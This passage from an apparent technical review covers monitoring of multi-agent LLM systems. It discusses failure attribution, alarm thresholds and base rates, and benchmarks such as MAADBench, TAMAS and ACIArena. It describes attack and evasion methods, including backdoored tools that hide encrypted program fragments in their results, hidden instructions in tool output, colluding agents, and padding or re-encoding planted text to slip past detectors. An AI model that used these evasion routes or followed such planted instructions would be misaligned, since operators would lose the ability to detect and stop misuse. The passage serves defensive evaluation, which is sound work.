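The researchers may have calculated the joint accuracy for all three roles by multiplying the three separate accuracies rather than by counting runs. In all six combinations of benchmark and framework, the reported figure is within 0.1 percentage points of that product. For AutoGen on TAMAS, for example, 0.860 × 0.807 × 0.734 = 0.509. Real errors would rarely be so close to independent. If CASPIAN's mistakes tend to occur in the same runs, the true joint accuracy is higher.

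An operator can act on the origin alone, for example by pausing that agent or checking what it last read. But they would pause the wrong agent in about one cascade in seven at best and more than one in four at worst. CASPIAN also identifies likely routes of spread and the main channel on each. It chose the correct channel for 80% to 89% of the routes.

### Attribution after the run

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of automated failure attribution. It introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best method identified the agent in 53.5% of runs but the exact step in only 14.2%.

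Later methods have improved on this. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, the best methods published by October 2026 got 52% of steps correct on the 126 runs from automatically assembled teams and 28% on the 58 runs from hand-built systems.

CASPIAN's scores for finding the origin, 73% to 86%, are much higher than those for Who&When, but the tasks differ, so the scores do not mean that attribution is easier during a run. CASPIAN has to find the agent where a planted attack entered, and the test included only attacks that succeeded. In Who&When, the task is to find the exact step where an agent made its own mistake, which may look reasonable until much later.

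Finding the approximate step that caused a failure is easier than finding the exact one, and can still save an investigator time. *DeFA* (2026) tested a language-model judge that went through the Who&When runs step by step. In three sets of results, the judge named the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs, came within three steps in 59% to 61%, and named the correct agent in 41% to 47%. Several studies report scores with such a tolerance, including *DeFA* and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another attribution benchmark.

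A simple rule about position can also score high. In most of the failed customer-service runs from *Structural Baselines Matter*, the agent gave up before finishing the task, and the researchers by convention labeled the point where it gave up as the decisive step. On three groups of these runs, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, without reading any of the run. The paper therefore recommends reporting how much a method improves on the best positional rule.

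On Who&When, the best such rule for the automatically assembled teams is to name the first step, which is correct 16% of the time. For the hand-built systems, it is to name the last step, which is correct 12% of the time. The best published methods clearly beat both rules, but the original study's result for the hand-built systems, 8.8%, is lower than the 12% from naming the last step.

Some failures have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter* looked for such steps by replaying each customer-service run and checking after every change to the database whether the agent could still reach its goal. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agent, it found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). Across other agents and tasks, the share ranged from 0% to 87%. The paper also cites TRAIL, a collection of 143 annotated traces, 81% of which contain more than one error.

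Newer benchmarks avoid this ambiguity by planting the error. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, so they knew which agent and step were responsible. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the collection's single-agent runs, because methods already get nearly all of them right, and tests on 1,750 multi-agent runs. *StepFinder* (2026) also creates failures for training, by having a language model write new reasoning with a known mistake, but it tests on the original Who&When runs.

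The source of a planted error is known, but investigators of a real failure may reasonably disagree about which step caused it. In the week of the wrong film price, one could blame the research agent for misreporting the figure, and another could blame the analyst agent for not comparing it with last year's price. Correcting either step would have prevented the bad recommendation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses such cases with a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled examples that can have more than one correct answer.

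## Setting the alarm threshold

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and 10 of those runs are under attack. A detector that catches 99.5% of attacks and has a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones a day, a precision of 9%. CASPIAN's rates on AutoGen, 86.8% detection and 5% false alarms, would produce about 9 correct alarms and 500 false ones a day, a precision of 1.7%.

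Most alarms are false because good runs vastly outnumber attacked ones. If *π* is the share of runs under attack, *r* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Half of the alarms are right when *πr* equals (1 − *π*)*f*. To reach that point, the first detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Improving the detection rate barely helps, because detecting every attack would add only one correct alarm every 20 days. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove 50 false alarms every day.

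Precision also depends heavily on *π*, which few companies know. If one run in 100 were under attack instead of one in 1,000, the first detector's precision would be 50%. On a benchmark where half of the runs contain attacks, it would be 99%.

Axelsson made this argument about attacks on ordinary computers in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper's example is a small office whose machines log 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if the detector catches both, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. At one in 1,000, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and precision is around 2%.

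Axelsson assumed that one security officer, probably with other duties, would handle all the alarms. Nobody had measured how many false alarms such an officer would tolerate. But studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people stop trusting a warning device by the time half of its alarms are false. For both detectors in the example above, far more than half of the alarms are false.

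### An attack in pieces

The 99.5% figure comes from *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), which studies an attack that uses several tampered tools. Each tool does its normal job but adds a fragment of an encrypted program to its results. After the agents finish, a component outside them collects the fragments and runs the program. The agents behave normally throughout because none of them holds the whole program and the fragments contain no instructions for them to follow.

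The researchers built a system with a manager and three sub-agents that work in parallel. They ran it with five language models and in two tool environments. One environment was a company database, and the other offered tools for weather, news and geography. This produced 2,082 runs with an average of 14 steps:

| Kind of run | Runs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No fragments | 1,101 | Safe |
| Fragments, but the program did not run | 553 | Safe |
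| Fragments, and the program ran | 428 | Unsafe |

The detector uses gradient boosting, as did XGBoost in Zavrak's tests. Its inputs are simple statistics of the run's text so far. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained it on prefixes of every length. They then scored each test run as its prefix grew and recorded the first step at which the score crossed the threshold.

With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms on runs without fragments, the detector caught 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left in the run. Stopping the run at that point would prevent the attack, because the program is assembled only after the last step, but only if a trusted layer of software controls what happens to the agents' data afterwards. If the fragments could assemble themselves during the run, there might be no time left to stop the attack.

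The long warning also depends on when the attack begins. The median alarm came at the first step, and fewer than 1% of detected attacks triggered an alarm before their first fragment appeared, so in about half of the runs the attack must have begun at the first step. An attack from a web page that an agent opens halfway through its work would leave less time to respond.

### Two false-alarm rates for one detector

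The detector raised alarms on 1.1% of the runs without fragments but on 27.6% of all safe runs. The difference comes from the failed attacks, which the researchers labelled safe. The two rates imply that the detector flagged about 12 of the 1,101 runs without fragments and about 444 (80%) of the 553 failed attacks. A detector that reads only the start of a run has little way of telling which attacks will fail later. Most operators would also want to know that a tool was planting encrypted code, even if the code never ran.

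The lower rate is a better guide to an operator's daily workload, because a third of the safe runs in the test were failed attacks, far more than a company would normally have. At the test's 44% attack success rate, a company with 10 successful attacks a day would also have about 13 failed ones. The detector would raise about 10 alarms on the successful attacks, 10 on the failed ones and 110 on everything else. About 8% of the alarms would point to a successful attack, and 16% to an attack of either kind.

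### Warning time against false alarms

Fernandez Arias and colleagues also trained a version of the detector on complete runs only. It raised alarms later than the version trained on prefixes, but it raised fewer false alarms.

| Threshold | Attacks detected | Median steps left | Alarms on runs without fragments | Alarms on failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.1% | 5 | 0.4% | 30.7% |
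| 0.75 | 94.9% | 4 | 0.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 3 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

In a company with 10 attacks in 10,000 runs a day, the strictest threshold would give about 9 correct alarms and 20 false ones, a precision of 30%. It would miss one attack in seven and leave nine fewer steps to act than the prefix-trained detector. The precision is uncertain because the 0.2% false-alarm rate is based on only two runs out of 1,101. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.65%, or 2 to 65 false alarms a day.

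PrefixGuard's warning time depends on its horizon, the number of steps ahead within which it predicts failure, as well as on the alarm threshold. Huang and colleagues found that a longer horizon always gave earlier warnings but did not always catch more failures. On one benchmark, detection fell steadily as the horizon grew. A longer horizon marks more early steps as risky during training, including many that look harmless, which makes it harder to find a good threshold.

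A monitor can also raise an alarm too early, before the agent has done anything harmful. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on runs of coding agents in which annotators had marked the first harmful step. Language models wrote the runs, using 127 patterns drawn from real incidents. One monitor, with 847 text-matching rules, raised an alarm in 86% of the harmful runs. But only 23% of those alarms came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it, about the same share as for alarms raised at random times. More than three-quarters came earlier, in response to harmless code. A test that scores whole runs counts all of these alarms as detections, although the monitor gave a timely alarm in only about 20% of harmful runs (0.86 × 0.23).

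### What the detector relied on

Encrypted text is easy to spot because it makes a tool's result longer and has high entropy, meaning its characters are almost random. To test how much the detector depended on these cues, Fernandez Arias and colleagues rewrote the fragments in the logs as ordinary English words that encode the same program. They also built a detector that reads only the latest step, to check whether the earlier steps contribute anything.

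The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector caught at a false-alarm budget of 1% on runs without fragments.

| Detector | Given the length of the text | Encrypted fragments | Fragments as English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | Yes | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Whole prefix | No | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| Latest step only | Yes | 100% | 77.8% |
| Latest step only | No | 93.7% | 30.4% |

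For encrypted fragments, the detector could usually catch the attack from one step, even though the attack spread its program over several agents. Reading the whole prefix helped only when the detector had no length information, by about 6 percentage points for encrypted fragments and 14 for English words. With English words, this advantage appeared with all five language models in the database environment but with only one of the five in the other environment.

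The loss of both cues also delayed the alarms. At its most sensitive threshold, the version trained on complete runs still flagged 98.6% of attacks before the run ended, but the median alarm came at step 12. Only 22% of the runs had an alarm before the last fragment arrived. All these results come from edited logs. The agents never read the English version, so the test could not capture any effect it might have had on their behaviour.

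Detectors that learned only from clean runs did much worse. None of the three standard outlier models tested reached an AUROC of 0.7, even when trained on clean runs from both environments. When trained in one environment and tested in the other, they performed at or below chance. In one direction, all three scored the attacked runs as more typical than the safe ones. The models used averages over the whole run, which dilute a fragment that appears in one or two steps, much as averaging hid single bad steps in Advani's experiments. AgentDoG, a guard trained to recognise unsafe behaviour, flagged 92% of all runs and was less accurate than labelling every run safe.

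### Moving a threshold to a new environment

A detector can still rank runs well on unfamiliar data but be useless for raising alarms. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained one on the weather, news and geography tools and tested it on the company database. Its AUROC was 0.864, but its F1 was 0.000 because it flagged none of the attacks.

The threshold was in the wrong place. Suppose good runs in the first environment score about 0.2 and attacked runs about 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them well. In the second environment, ordinary text is different, and the scores are about 0.05 and 0.3. Attacked runs still score higher than good ones, so AUROC remains high, but no run reaches the threshold.

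The failure depended on the direction of the move. F1 was 0.647 from the database to the other tools, and 0.891 on new tasks within familiar environments. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the runs did better in the harder direction, from the other tools to the database, with an F1 of 0.531, but slightly worse from the database to the other tools, with 0.639.

An operator can correct the threshold for a new environment without retraining the detector or collecting examples of attacks. The operator scores clean runs from that environment and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them triggers false alarms. The detection rate then depends on how far apart the scores of clean and attacked runs are. If each set of scores followed a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.864 would correspond to a detection rate of 46% at 5% false alarms and 22% at 1%.

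A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss attacks at the threshold an operator would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors of prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with tools. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One monitor of the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which an injection succeeded. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, and an operator would never use most of them.

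Thresholds can also miss their target false-alarm rate within a single benchmark. Gao set thresholds on 100 clean cases to give 10% false alarms, but they flagged 19% to 20% of the clean cases in the test. Gao calculates that chance would produce even the smaller gap less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have differed from those used to set the thresholds. *ConfGuard* (2026), which covers agents that plan machine maintenance, likewise concludes that calibration data must come from the conditions in which the monitor will be used.

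Setting a threshold also takes a minimum number of clean runs. If the operator places it at the highest score among *m* independent clean runs, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is nevertheless above *α* is at most (1 − *α*)^*m*. To keep this chance to 5%, the operator needs:

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

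The 200 past runs of the film task would be enough for a 5% limit but not for a 1% limit. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 independent clean cases were available, so the method set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

### Many checks in one run

As with the language-model judges, false alarms add up when a monitor checks a run after every step. With 14 steps and a 1% false-alarm rate at each, 13% of good runs would have at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The figure could be as low as 1% if the false alarms at every step fell in the same runs, and it would be 14% if no run had more than one. For 10,000 good runs a day, that range is about 100 to 1,400 runs with a false alarm. As Gao points out, the operator cannot determine the rate per run from the rate per step, however much step-level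 data they collect.

The operator can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on whole runs:

1. Score every prefix of each clean run.
2. Keep only the highest score from each run.
3. Choose the threshold that no more than the permitted number of these highest scores exceed.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to choose a single threshold. With 200 clean runs and a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, one of its two methods lets 9 runs exceed the threshold, which keeps the rate within the limit on average over possible samples of clean runs. Gao's rule lets only 4 exceed it, but gives 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit.

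Schirmer and colleagues tested their thresholds on mathematical solutions and conversations, but not on chains of agents. They compared the thresholds with e-valuators, more complex monitors that model the scores at each step separately. On the mathematics problems, the e-valuators caught more wrong solutions but much later than the simple thresholds, which usually raised the alarm about halfway through. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. When the scores came from the solution-writing model's own confidence instead of a model trained to check each step, the detection rate at 30% false alarms fell from over 90% to about 50%.

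*ConfGuard* compares thresholds set on separate stretches of data with thresholds calibrated on whole histories. The first kind missed their 5% target. With the second kind, the monitor wrongly flagged between 2.1% and 3.4% of a healthy machine's data on average, provided that the calibration machines were like the ones in use.

Correlation between alarms also determines how much evidence a second alarm adds. In the company with 10 attacks in 10,000 runs, an alarm from the 99.5% detector raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 9%. A second alarm with independent errors would raise it to 91%. But an alarm at the next step of the same run is based on mostly the same text, so it may add almost nothing. An alarm from another kind of detector, or from a different run that used the same tool, is better evidence.

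*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that wait for more evidence before responding to an alarm, because acting on every alarm wastes effort when intruders are rare, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Waiting is easier to accept when an attacker needs several runs to do damage than when one email is enough.

### One threshold or several

A single threshold for all tasks can concentrate false alarms in a few of them. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms flagged two of 75 clean cases, or 2.7%. Both were Slack messaging tasks, and they made up 14% of the clean Slack cases. The people who handle those tasks would be interrupted far more often than they would be at the overall rate. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of task spreads false alarms more evenly, but each threshold needs its own clean runs, at least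 59 for a 5% limit.

Giving each agent its own threshold raises a similar difficulty. If the three agents in the film task each have a 1% false-alarm rate per run, up to 3% of good runs will trigger an alarm. To hold the whole chain to 1%, the operator could lower each agent's rate to a third of a percent, much as Marín and Chaudhary tighten their limits for two checks. Each agent's threshold would then require about 900 clean runs instead of 299.

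The operator could instead put the agents' scores on a common scale, for example by replacing each score with its rank among that agent's own clean runs. The highest rank in a run becomes the score for the whole chain, so the operator needs only one threshold. The common scale also keeps an agent whose scores normally vary a lot from dominating the alarms. The operator should set the threshold on clean runs that were not used for the ranking.

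Scores may also change systematically as a run goes on, and a single threshold can't adjust for that. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work. When tasks are short, few clean runs would reach the late steps, so thresholds for those steps would be hard to set.

The case for different thresholds is stronger when alarms have different consequences. In the film task, delaying an email to an outside address by a minute does little harm, but a contract sent by mistake cannot be recovered. The monitor could therefore use a low threshold just before such an email and a higher one before a database query. The operator would have to calibrate the two together, since both add to the number of false alarms in a run.

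### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

A fast detector can screen every run and pass only the suspicious ones to a slower check. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a paper on dividing work between small and large models, gives the expected cost as *C₁* + *ρC₂*, where *C₁* is the cost of screening, *C₂* is the cost of the second check, and *ρ* = *πr* + (1 − *π*)*f* is the share of cases that reach the second check.

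For the detector with a 99.5% detection rate and 1% false alarms, *ρ* is 1.1%. If the second check is a language model that costs 100 times as much as the screening, the average run costs 2.1 times as much as screening alone, compared with 100 times if the language model checked every run instead.

Suppose the second check confirms 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 10% of the good runs. About 9 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain each day, and precision rises from 9% to just under 50%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a good run that looks strange to the first may also look strange to the second. The second check that Solomon and colleagues added to LumiMAS removed about 60% of false alarms. At that rate, 40 false alarms would remain here each day, and precision would be at most 20%.

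The second check never receives attacks that the first one misses, so the first threshold should be low enough to pass doubtful cases on to it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with exact rules wherever a policy is exact, and using an agent as judge only where the order of events and the changing state of the system make it necessary. A rule that compares an email address with a list takes almost no compute and needs no threshold.

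### How many alerts people can review

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises operators to convert a detector's rates into the number of cases that people must review. Suppose the company's staff can investigate 40 alerts a day. About 10 of these will be real attacks, so the staff can handle at most 30 false alarms from the 9,990 good runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

When alerts exceed that limit, staff can miss more attacks than they would with a stricter threshold. The detector with a 99.5% detection rate and 1% false alarms produces 110 alerts a day. If staff pick 40 of them at random, they investigate about 36% of the attacks. At its strictest threshold, the version that Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained on complete runs would produce about 29 alerts a day. Staff could investigate them all and would find 86% of the attacks, if the 0.2% false-alarm rate held up in use.

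Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first would narrow this difference if attacked runs tend to score higher than false alarms. The system should also combine alarms from the same run into one alert. Otherwise, a run that stays above the threshold for ten steps will take up a quarter of the staff's daily capacity.

Few reviews will finish before the run ends. The contract theft in the film task took 46 seconds from the first hand-off to the email. Unless the harness holds the email until someone has read the alert, even twelve steps of warning may not give a person enough time to act.

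## Testing a detector before relying on it

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied its own share. Six did not test on a second benchmark, and only one tried an adaptive attacker. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some detectors.

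A company can avoid the most common mistakes by testing in this order:

1. **Collect clean runs in realistic proportions,** including rare but legitimate tasks. Otherwise the tester may take a low false-alarm rate on easy runs for a low rate at work.
2. **Inject faults and attacks in separate runs.** A combined score can suggest that a detector catches both when it catches only one.
3. **Keep whole tasks and whole environments out of the training data.** A detector that has memorised tools or phrases can otherwise seem to recognise attacks.
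4. **Fix the false-alarm rate before comparing detectors.** If the rates differ, the detector that raises the most alarms may look like the best one.
5. **Add a detector that reads only one step.** Without it, the tester may conclude that the alarm depended on evidence from several agents when a single message gave the attack away.
6. **Let an attacker who knows the detector try to evade it.** A high score on fixed attacks does not show that the detector will stop people who adapt.

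### Clean runs and injected faults

The kind of clean run can matter as much as the number of clean runs. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple classifier that reads which tools an agent used and behavioural features such as run length. It flagged 12% of ordinary clean runs and 39% of clean runs that resembled attacks. If 2% of all runs were under attack, the classifier's precision would be 12% if every clean run were ordinary and 4% if every clean run resembled an attack. The tester therefore needs to know roughly how often legitimate work looks strange, as the lawyer's request does in the film company.

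Attacks can be more common in the test than in actual use, because the precision formula works for any attack share. An earlier version of the same study instead discarded attacks to reach the target share, which made the uncertainty range about two and a half times as wide.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Testers therefore have to cause them deliberately. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into messages between agents, calls to the language model and tool calls. It also saves matching traces of the runs with and without the fault.

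Matching good and bad runs matters because a detector can learn any accidental difference between them. AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic runs, used different templates for different kinds of run. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training runs and 5% of the attacked ones. A classifier using only words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.999. Removing all digits barely changed its score, because many other words also distinguished the templates.

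### New tools and new benchmarks

In Zavrak's tests, holding out tasks exposed the weakness of relying on tool names, but this method can miss it when the new tasks use familiar tools. In AgentDrift, all tasks in the same field use the same tools, and Abbasi and colleagues found no measurable loss on new tasks. They then hid the tool names from already trained detectors. The table compares the results when every tool was familiar and when none was.

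| Detector | AUROC, familiar tools | AUROC, unfamiliar tools | False alarms, familiar tools | False alarms, unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The sequence network went from the best detector to the worst because it replaces every unfamiliar tool with the same stand-in symbol, which never occurred in its training data. When the researchers replaced a random fifth of the tool names with this symbol during training, the network's AUROC fell only to 0.794 and its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

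Detectors did even worse on a benchmark they had not been trained on. Five detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on recorded runs from AgentDojo, no better than guessing. When the researchers trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on new AgentDojo tasks, the AUROCs were 0.74 to 0.996. Testers need this second result to know whether a detector transfers badly or whether no detector of its type would work on the benchmark.

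AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request, did transfer. It needed no training on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with both Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. That result may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false-alarm rate was 4% on AgentDojo but 31% on AgentDrift.

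### Fair comparisons and attackers who adapt

Choosing a detector requires comparing how many alarms it raises as well as how many attacks it catches. On AgentDrift, the behaviour-only detector caught 80% of attacks and the sequence network caught 68%. But if 2% of runs were under attack, the behaviour-only detector would raise 294 alarms per 1,000 runs, compared with 58 for the sequence network.

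A threshold can miss its target false-alarm rate, so the tester should report the actual rate for each threshold. Fernandez Arias and colleagues aimed for 1% when they compared their whole-prefix and one-step detectors, and the actual rates were 1.0% to 1.7%. The two detectors did about equally well on encrypted fragments, so they recommend always comparing a whole-prefix detector with a one-step detector.

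A text search is an even simpler baseline. In AgentDojo, a rule that looks for five fixed attack phrases separates compromised runs from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.998. A score of 0.99 there is therefore not evidence that a detector can do more than find those phrases.

Attackers can control some of the cues that detectors rely on. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each attacked AgentDrift run. The detection rate fell from 77% to 3% for the classifier that reads tools and behaviour, and from 68% to zero for the sequence network. Both had relied on attacked runs having shorter tool results. They edited recorded runs, so they did not test whether the longer text would still fool an agent. A full adaptive test has to check that the attack works, then measure how many successful attacks the detector catches at the same threshold.

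### MAADBench

Fixed collections of runs go out of date as companies replace the models behind their agents, and newer models may have seen the tasks in training. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates new tasks and new runs.

The tasks are text-based escape rooms. A team of agents decides the order in which to solve a room's puzzles. For each puzzle, they find a clue, solve it, read an instrument and apply the result, sometimes using a tool. In one room, the real clue is two Python programs, while a fake clue contains a program that cannot run. The real thermometer reads 88°C, and a fake one reads −218°C in a comfortable room.

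Software assembles the rooms from smaller problems, which can be combined in about 10³⁷ ways. The tester refreshes the benchmark by drawing new rooms or running a new model through them. The software has the correct result of every action, so it can label each action right or wrong without a human or a language-model judge. An anomaly in this benchmark is a wrong action by an agent, so the results apply to accidental errors and not to attacks.

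The published collection contains 5,200 runs by five models in 200 rooms. The table shows each model's success rate on three of the seven kinds of action and on solving the whole room.

| Model | Choosing a puzzle | Finding the clue | Applying the result | Whole room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 99.8% | 75.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 46.2% | 64.1% | 35.8% |
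| GPT-4.1 | 70.9% | 97.2% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.6% | 98.3% | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Ma and colleagues measured propagation as the share of failures in one kind of action that were followed by a failure in another. For the Claude and GPT models, a failure in finding the clue was often followed by failures in solving it, in using a tool and especially in applying the result. DeepSeek-R1's failures were spread more widely. These rates do not prove that the first failure caused the second, because a hard puzzle can cause both. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of failures occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved.

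The researchers then tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, a fifth of which were wrong. The best results depended heavily on how much labelled data the detector had.

| Examples used in training | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemma 4, a language model | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, a graph network | 0.70 |
| 5% of anomalies labelled | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
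| All actions labelled | XGBoost | 0.88 |

Even the 0.88 may overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers divided the actions at random within each class, which may have put actions from the same room on both sides of the split.

Choosing the wrong puzzle was the hardest error to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51. Detectors also tended to miss the first error in a chain, where an alarm would be most useful. They caught these errors up to 4 percentage points less often than errors in the same kinds of action overall. For errors in the middle of a chain, the detection rate was up to 12 points higher. A language model used as a detector could do well on one model's runs and badly on another's, with AUROC differing by up to 0.38.

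### TAMAS, ACIArena and MAS-FIRE

*TAMAS* contains 300 attack tasks and 100 harmless ones. It covers five fields, including finance and law, with a team of four agents in each. The six types of attack include hidden instructions and colluding agents. *TAMAS* uses ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B.

The tests covered teams with an orchestrator, teams that took turns in a fixed order, and teams whose members chose who went next. In the AutoGen framework, instructions hidden in tool results succeeded in 27% of runs with an orchestrator and in 56% of runs with fixed turns.

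The benchmark measures how often attacks succeed and how well agents do harmless tasks, but not how well a monitor detects attacks. It also leaves out accidental faults. For several types of attack, the setup gives the agents an extra tool that performs the malicious action. A detector trained on these runs might learn little more than the names of those tools.

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,356 cases with 28 attacks. The attacks enter through outside inputs, agents' role descriptions or messages, and aim to redirect the system, spoil its work or steal information. Every case pairs a harmless task with an attack. The researchers measured ordinary performance by running the tasks without the attacks.

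The benchmark includes six systems with various topologies, including MetaGPT, AutoGen and LLM Debate. Each run has only one malicious agent. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B; the researchers did not try newer ones because of the cost. All tasks are in mathematics, coding, science or medicine and have answers that software can check, so the benchmark omits open-ended office work such as the film task.

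The researchers created the attacks by repeatedly altering an instruction, running the variants on several systems and keeping the one that a language-model judge rated most harmful and most similar to ordinary text. A tester could create an adaptive attacker by adding a detector's alarm score to this loop.

The MAS-FIRE framework injects faults into multi-agent systems, so it covers accidents, which the other two benchmarks leave out. According to *When Messages Go Wrong*, its faults include failures of communication between agents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides AgentChaosBench, a ready-made set of 275 traces from five multi-agent systems with ten types of runtime fault. To measure false alarms, a tester also needs fault-free runs from the same systems.

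### Why the published scores do not form a ranking

The table shows the conditions behind some of the main published results. A dash means that no such test was reported.

| Detector | Runs | Agents per run | Clean runs | New environment | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS by Solomon and colleagues | Executed | 3 to 5 | Yes | Same application with a new tool | – |
| Trajectory Guard | Sequences with inserted steps | 1 | About half | Attacked or failed runs only | – |
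| TraceAegis | Altered traces, plus one real product | 1 | About half | – | – |
| Zavrak's classifiers | Executed | 1 | 14% | New tasks only | – |
| TrajAD | Good runs with an altered step and a new ending | 1 | Half | One new field | – |
| PrefixGuard | Executed | 1 | Successful runs | – | Does not apply |
| AgentShield | Executed | 1 | 485 | – | 48 attacks |
| BlindGuard | Executed | 8 | Accuracy of answers only | – | Simple imitation |
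| SentinelAgent | Two case studies | Several | No rates | – | – |
| Fernandez Arias and colleagues | Executed, some edited later | 4 | 1,101 of 2,082 | Yes, in both directions | – |
| CASPIAN | Executed | Small teams | 169 of 727 scenarios | Four frameworks, no training | – |

None of these detectors has had both a transfer test and an adaptive test. Their tests also differ so much in the share of clean runs that the same F1 can reflect very different performance. In Zavrak's main test, 86% of runs were attacks, so a monitor that flagged every run would have an F1 of 0.93. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.92 in its own test, where about 45% of sequences were bad. If only 2% were bad, its F1 would be about 0.42, assuming the same detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

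The scores also measure different things. BlindGuard's AUROC compares agents within a run, CASPIAN's compares whole runs, and those in MAADBench compare single actions. A fair ranking requires running the detectors on the same logs at the same false-alarm rate.

### Tests by other researchers

Several groups have tested detectors that others developed, but none of the tests below repeats the original experiment with the same code, tasks and agents.

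An and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on coding tasks. In AutoGen, it reduced the success rate of hijacking attacks from 93% to 67%, but the share of tasks solved when there was no attack also fell, from 58% to 40%. In MetaGPT, the success rate of attacks meant to spoil the work rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers attribute the poor results to G-Safeguard's design, which assumes identical agents that vote on an answer. They were presenting a defence of their own, but their explanation fits the concern about cutting off an agent whose work no other agent can do.

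G-Safeguard did better in MAADBench, with an AUROC of 0.83 when it had labels for every action. That test measured only detection and left out the damage from cutting off agents. Ma and colleagues also tested BlindGuard, and no detector that learned only from normal actions scored above 0.70.

The closest thing to a replication is a test of DriftNet, a detector whose developers have not released its code. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt its architecture and roughly reproduced the published F1 of 0.983, scoring 0.973 on new AgentDrift tasks, although the two setups were not identical. This performance did not carry over to AgentDojo, another benchmark, where the rebuilt detector had an AUROC of 0.48.

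The newest models used as agents in these outside tests were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, both in MAADBench. Abbasi and colleagues used the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only as a monitor reading recorded runs of older models such as GPT-4o. None of these tests measured how well a detector works on agents running on the latest models.

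## What deployed systems have shown, and what to do after an alarm

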